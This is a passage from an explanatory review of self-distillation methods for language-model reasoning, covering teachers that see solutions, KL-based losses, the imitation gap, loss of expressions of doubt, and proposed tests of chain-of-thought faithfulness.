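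Lee and colleagues tested this trade-off once, by adding chains written with the answer in view for the problems that the model had failed. These made up 45.8% of the combined training set for Qwen3-8B. The student scored 91.2% on MATH-500, compared with 95.2% when trained only on the answer-blind chains. A weaker model scored 90.7% with the added chains and 92.2% without them. Both models scored higher when the hard problems were left out, but the researchers reported this comparison only for MATH-500. Any benefit from hard training problems would be more likely to appear on a harder test such as AIME.

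*Beyond the Answer* found the opposite on questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. On 2Wiki, a benchmark not used in training, Qwen3-8B scored 52.1% after training on its own correct reasoning and 61.3% after STaR-style training. In the paper's own method, a second model repairs the student model's failed reasoning using the correct answer. Replacing the repaired reasoning with the student's original attempts lowered the 2Wiki score from 68.6% to 62.6%, but had little effect on the benchmark that supplied the training questions. On another benchmark, which uses long documents and multiple-choice questions, STaR-style training led to a lower score than training on the model's own correct reasoning.

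The supplied documents may explain the different result. A model that knows the answer can find the passages that support it and write reasoning that a student could have produced from the same material. A hard mathematics problem has no such passages. If the model has already failed to find a derivation, telling it to derive the answer from scratch may lead it to invent the missing step. Lee and colleagues tested that instruction only on problems the model had solved unaided.

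## Training with a teacher that sees the solution

STaR and the experiments by Lee and colleagues train a student on text that a generator wrote knowing the answer. In a newer method, the student instead writes its own attempt at a problem, and a teacher that has the solution scores it token by token. The student can still pick up habits that make sense only for a model that has the solution.

### Help that is available only in training

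In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist described learning using privileged information, in which training examples come with information that the trained model won't have. For example, a program that learns to diagnose from scans might train with surgeons' notes on the same patients. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of later research, explains that this information only identified which examples were difficult and never entered the final decision.

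Distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, is a special case of this framework. The teacher is usually a larger model, but in on-policy self-distillation it is a copy of the student with more information in its prompt. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself. A student that trains only on finished solutions learns to continue correct text, and may do badly once it makes a mistake.

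### One update, step by step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied the method to mathematics. In one example, the student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a worked solution, which arrives at 14, and an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. One update has four steps:

1. The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens from the problem alone.
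2. The model processes this attempt twice, once after the student's prompt and once after the teacher's. This gives two sets of next-token probabilities at every position. The teacher writes nothing.
3. A loss measures the gap between the two sets, averaged over the attempt.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the student gives to token v at position t, and qₜ(v) the probability that the teacher gives it. Both depend on the problem and the student's earlier tokens, but qₜ also depends on the solution. For an attempt of T tokens, the loss is

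L = (1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) × log [qₜ(v) / pₜ(v)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points out that a single complete solution determines the teacher's probabilities at every position, so a student that solves the problem in another valid way is still compared with a teacher that was shown that one solution.

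Here is an invented example. The student has just finished a calculation, and the next token could be "So", "Wait" or something else.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 60% | 90% | more likely |
| "Wait" | 30% | 5% | less likely |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | less likely |

The loss at this position is

0.90 × log(0.90/0.60) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.30) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.24 nats.

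Training pushes each token up or down in proportion to q − p, which is +0.30 for "So" and −0.25 for "Wait". The formula has no term for whether the student's calculation was right.

Zhao and colleagues noticed that connecting words often produced larger gaps than mathematical content did. To stop such words from dominating the loss, they capped how much any one token could add to it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar method, SDPO, at about the same time. Its teacher sees feedback, such as the error message from a program the student wrote, or one of the student's successful attempts at the same problem. SDPO also slowly updates the teacher's weights toward the student's.

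### Reported gains

Both teams compared their method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several attempts at a problem and makes the more successful ones more likely, but gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

Zhao and colleagues raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO reached 37.7%. They raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.8% to 64.8%, while GRPO reached 64.0%. These are the best results during training, and the larger model scored 63.4% at the final step. The student wrote one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Robert and Qader caution that AIME, one of the competitions, has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

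SDPO's largest gains were in chemistry. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B rose from 41.2% to 80.9%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. Olmo3-7B-Instruct rose from 22.8% to 80.0%, compared with 57.5% for the better of two versions of GRPO. SDPO also did better in contest programming, scoring 48.8% to GRPO's 41.2%, but GRPO did better in biology for both models.

SDPO's responses were also less than a third as long on average. Hübotter and colleagues show two responses to a question about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option, while the model trained with SDPO chose the right one in 764 tokens. The SDPO response's main argument was that such values typically fall between 2.0 and 3.0, a range that contained only one of the options. This response is easy to read but gives readers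 little to check.

### The imitation gap

A student can't copy choices that depend on information it lacks. Suppose that a problem leaves the student with two answers that seem equally likely, and the teacher, which knows the right one, gives it a probability of 1. If the student gives the first answer probability p, its average loss is

½ × log(1/p) + ½ × log(1/(1 − p)).

This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Assigning 90% to the first answer would raise it to about 1.20. The best student therefore still gives each answer a probability of one half, and no amount of training removes the remaining log 2, which is exactly the one bit of information that the teacher has and the student doesn't.

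*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves the general version. The best student matches the teacher's probabilities averaged over the solutions that might be in the teacher's prompt, given what the student can see. The remaining loss equals the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

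So far the student is not overconfident, because one half is the right probability. The harm comes from habits that don't depend on which answer is right. Suppose a quick check would raise the student's chance of success from 50% to 80%. The teacher has the solution, so it skips the check whichever answer is correct. The student can copy this habit perfectly, but without the solution it has to guess, so its accuracy is 50% instead of 80%.

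Robotics researchers encountered this problem earlier. Robert and Qader describe a driving program that trained with the exact layout of the road and then taught a second program that had only a camera. This worked because the camera image contained the information the second program needed. Weihs and colleagues showed that a student can learn poor behaviour when its teacher acts on information the student can't observe. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it without the teacher. The solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so whether a student can reconstruct it depends on the student's ability.

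Hossain and colleagues measured this by cutting off a model's attempts partway and having the same model continue them with different information. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B then reached the correct answer.

| Extra information | Attempts that had failed | Attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 95% |
| Full solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |

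The solution helped most with attempts that the model could not correct on its own. About 70% of the attempts used in standard training never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the token limit. The method's benefit also shrank as model size increased, from 3.05 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.14 for Qwen3-8B.

Hossain and colleagues then trained only on attempts that had reached the correct answer. The teacher saw another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one, instead of the solution. This improved all three model sizes by 3.2 to 3.8 points, but it required eight attempts per problem instead of one.

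### Fewer expressions of doubt

A teacher that has the solution has little reason to express doubt with words like "Wait". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that this causes much of the damage to reasoning. They call a model's written expressions of uncertainty about its own reasoning "epistemic verbalization".

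An earlier paper by the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), gives a reason to think such expressions are useful. The researchers cut off failed attempts and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which does not say where the error is. About 15% of these attempts then reached the right answer. But only about a quarter of the doubts that reasoning models raised unprompted came when the reasoning had gone wrong.

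To test how seeing a solution affects a model's use of these expressions, Kim and colleagues counted ten markers, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", in responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used 100 problems that the model sometimes solved unaided. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| What the model saw | Average score | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
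|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written from the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |

Markers fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response when the model saw the full solution. Much of this drop came from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds. The short solution in the third row presumably still gave the answer, yet it reduced the markers by only 12%. Knowing the answer may therefore matter less here than having a complete line of reasoning to condense.

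The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. The table shows its accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| Responses from the problem only | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| Responses from the full solution | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

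Correct but confident text therefore did a lot of damage. The experiment doesn't show that the missing markers caused it, because the two kinds of response also differed in length (about 12,000 tokens versus 2,000). Lee and colleagues found that shortening reasoning chains written without seeing the answer did no harm, but they removed far less text.

#### Runs on the student's own attempts

The results were similar when the student trained on its own attempts. Kim and colleagues ran SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, giving the teacher full solutions. The DeepSeek model's AIME24 accuracy fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's copy of the solution reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

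Qwen3-8B also ended below its starting accuracy in its thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before answering. With that mode off, GRPO made its responses longer, with more markers, and its training score rose quickly. SDPO shortened its responses, and the model's AIME24 accuracy fell from 25% to 23%.

In most of these runs, the teacher's weights stayed fixed. When the researchers instead updated them slowly to track the student's weights, responses became even shorter and accuracy fell further. As the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, which then trains the student to be more confident still.

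#### Penalizing the words themselves

To test whether losing the markers causes harm, Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, without privileged information, and penalized every marker, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

This is the best evidence that suppressing such words contributes to the loss. However, the penalty also applies to ordinary uses of "check" or "likely", and it shortens the reasoning overall. Penalizing ten equally common words that express no doubt would show how much of the harm comes from disrupting the model's normal writing.

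### Why chemistry improved and mathematics did not

SDPO also removed expressions of doubt in chemistry, but accuracy rose there. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions, and the test questions are of the same types. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The mathematics problems are far more varied, and the test problems were not in the training set.

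They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. A model that repeatedly sees the same few problems can learn a direct route to each, so it has little need to reconsider its reasoning.

On AIME24 and MATH500, which were new to the model, SDPO hurt performance most after training on the fewest problems. A high training score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will do on other problems. The experiment changed only the number of problems, so it supports the explanation for chemistry but doesn't test it directly. Retesting the chemistry models on unfamiliar types of chemistry question would be a direct test.

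### References to a solution the student never saw

Some students copy the teacher's references to the solution as well as its confident tone. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that students working from the question alone sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution", even though only the teacher had been given one.

The same study shows that a better-informed teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 up to eight attempts at each of 725 problems, varying the information it received. They then trained students with each kind of teacher and tested them on AIME 2025 without that information.

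| Teacher's extra information | Problems the teacher solved | Problems the student solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (baseline) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

The test has only 30 problems, so the drop from 66% to 56% is about three problems, and the ranking of the students is uncertain. But none of them beat the baseline, even though their teachers improved greatly.

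To see what the teacher was pushing the student toward, the researchers let the teacher continue the text from points where it strongly disagreed with the student. In this test, the teacher's prompt contained a diagram of the solution's steps. Within 16 tokens, the continuations contained 507 explicit references to this private diagram and 64 recognizable corrections. The researchers don't report how often the trained students mentioned a solution, so these counts measure only the teacher's influence.

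Their remedy shows the teacher only the steps the student has already reached and the possible next steps. It also gives less weight to the teacher's advice where the student assigns the teacher's continuation a very high or very low probability. With eight attempts, students trained this way solved 72.5% of problems across four competitions, 6.7 percentage points more than with the standard method.

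### Teachers that see the wrong solution

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Hossain et al., 2026) found that a teacher given a solution to a different problem could still improve a student. If students learn from the solution, this change should have removed the benefit.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with five models. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy on mathematics competitions for two limits on the length of the student's training attempts.

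| Teacher's extra information | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solution to the problem | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to another problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Showing the teacher the right solution had at most a small advantage over showing it an unrelated one, and showing it only the answer worked worst. In a further test with Qwen3-1.7B, deliberately wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with one set of wrong answers.

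Much of the original gain may come from a difference in thinking mode between teacher and student, rather than from the solution. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the student wrote its training attempts with thinking mode off, and the teacher scored them with it on. Li, Xue and colleagues repeated this arrangement with three sizes of Qwen3 and raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed the solution but kept the difference in mode, accuracy still reached 55.4%, so about 70% of the gain remained. With both models in thinking mode, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

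After 50 training steps, self-distillation brought Qwen3-1.7B to 38.0% accuracy in 0.66 hours of processor time, and GRPO brought it to 37.1% in 114 hours. Over the same number of steps, both methods lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation and to 63.4% with GRPO. Self-distillation takes very little processor time, but its gains depend on the model and the settings.

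### Teachers as switches for thinking

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, propose that the teacher mainly controls how much the student reasons. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off. Without the cap on each token's contribution, the students moved closer to the teacher, wrote less and became less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B's AIME24 accuracy fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With a very low cap, the students moved away from the teacher, wrote more and improved. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

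The cap can reverse the direction of training because a token that reaches it stops contributing to the gradient. In the earlier example, "So" adds 0.90 × log(0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.36 to the loss, which is above the caps used in these studies. With "So" capped, only the teacher's remaining 10% of probability still pulls on the student. Each uncapped token then moves in proportion to q − 0.10 × p, and the capped token moves in proportion to −0.10 × p:

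- "So": −0.10 × 0.60 = −0.06
- "Wait": 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.30 = +0.02
- Anything else: 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10 = +0.04

The student becomes less likely to write "So" and more likely to write "Wait", although the teacher's probabilities favor the opposite change. Hossain and colleagues also proved that the cap reverses the direction in which training moves a capped token's probability.

He et al. then trained students to move away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B reached 73.8% on AIME24, and its responses became almost four times longer. The model still reached 71.5% when the teacher's prompt contained a solution to an unrelated problem. Pushing the student too strongly away from the teacher made every response run to the 32,000-token limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

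These gains probably reflect an ability the models already had. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 75.8% on AIME24 with thinking mode on, before any training, so the reversed method seems to have restored reasoning that the researchers had switched off. This supports the idea of a switch, at least for these models.

The evidence does not establish that the teacher never passes on knowledge. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the right solution rescued many failed attempts, while unrelated solutions did not help. A teacher's prompt can therefore contain useful information that the loss does not pass on.

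### Asking the teacher for a critique

One reason the loss might fail to pass on that information is that the teacher never has to look for the student's mistake. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) marked the errors in incorrect attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems. They measured how much the solution changed the teacher's probabilities just after the first error, compared with correct passages earlier in the same attempt.

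For Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, the change after an error was 0.17 standard deviations smaller than usual, so the teacher did not react to the mistake. The teacher's average score over a whole attempt also couldn't reliably separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

The researchers next had a model compare the attempt with the solution and write a critique that quoted and explained each error. They put this critique in the teacher's prompt in place of the solution. With critiques from GPT-5.2, the change after an error was 0.75 standard deviations above normal. The critiques encouraged self-correction mainly after errors. A self-correcting word such as "Wait" became the teacher's most likely next token at 23.9% of positions after an error and 7.7% after a sound passage, compared with 4.9% in both cases when the teacher saw the solution.

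Much of the benefit depends on which model writes the critique. GPT-5.2 found an error in 57% to 67% of the incorrect attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B found one in only about 20% of its own, and its critiques had much less effect on the teacher. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two judges that confirmed the marked errors, which may have favoured its critiques. Maniparambil and colleagues also ran the analysis on errors that people had marked. Their results on training students with a teacher that sees critiques are preliminary.

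Robert and Qader describe two comparisons that do measure trained students. Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher the student's attempt after a critic had rewritten only the wrong steps. Their students scored 5.27 points higher than students whose teacher saw the standard solution. Yu and colleagues used a stronger model as the teacher. Their students did best, scoring 71.3% on one test, when the teacher had step-by-step hints that left the calculations undone. Students scored 63.0% when the teacher had no extra information and 59.5% when it had the final answer.

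Showing the teacher only the final answer is therefore a poor choice in most of these comparisons, and partial help close to the student's own work looks most promising. Robert and Qader note that nobody has yet compared all these kinds of information in self-distillation using the same models and tests.

### Accuracy, doubt and faithfulness

A self-distilled student can lose accuracy, expressions of doubt or faithfulness, and one loss doesn't imply another. In chemistry, expressions of doubt became rarer while accuracy rose. More hesitation and more text are not useful in themselves. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a student's responses grew from about 4,000 tokens to the limit of 32,000, but its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 16.3% at best.

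A rise in average accuracy can also hide a loss. Robert and Qader cite a study by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%. But the share of problems the model could solve within 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%, because it had stopped finding some of the rarer solutions.

Most of the studies measure accuracy and many count expressions of doubt, but hardly any test faithfulness. A drop in expressions of doubt doesn't show whether explanations have become less faithful. If a student has learned to solve a type of chemistry question reliably, a confident explanation may describe its reasoning better than one full of second thoughts. But the student in the two-answer example skips the check and writes a confident explanation when it is right only half the time, so its text doesn't reflect its uncertainty. Researchers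 could look for such cases by running a student many times on the same problem and checking whether its responses express little doubt even when its answers vary.

Bringing the markers back wouldn't make the reasoning faithful either, because a model can learn to write "Wait" out of habit, just as it can learn to leave it out. The clearest evidence of unfaithful text in this research comes from the student models that mentioned a "given solution" when they hadn't been given one.

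A direct test would train two students on the same problems with the same teacher prompt, except that only the first student's teacher would also see the solution. Researchers could then give both students misleading hints and check whether they acknowledge them, or replace their chains of thought and check whether their answers change. If the first student acknowledged fewer hints than the second, or relied less on its chain of thought, then showing its teacher the solution would have made its explanations less faithful, even if it solved more problems.
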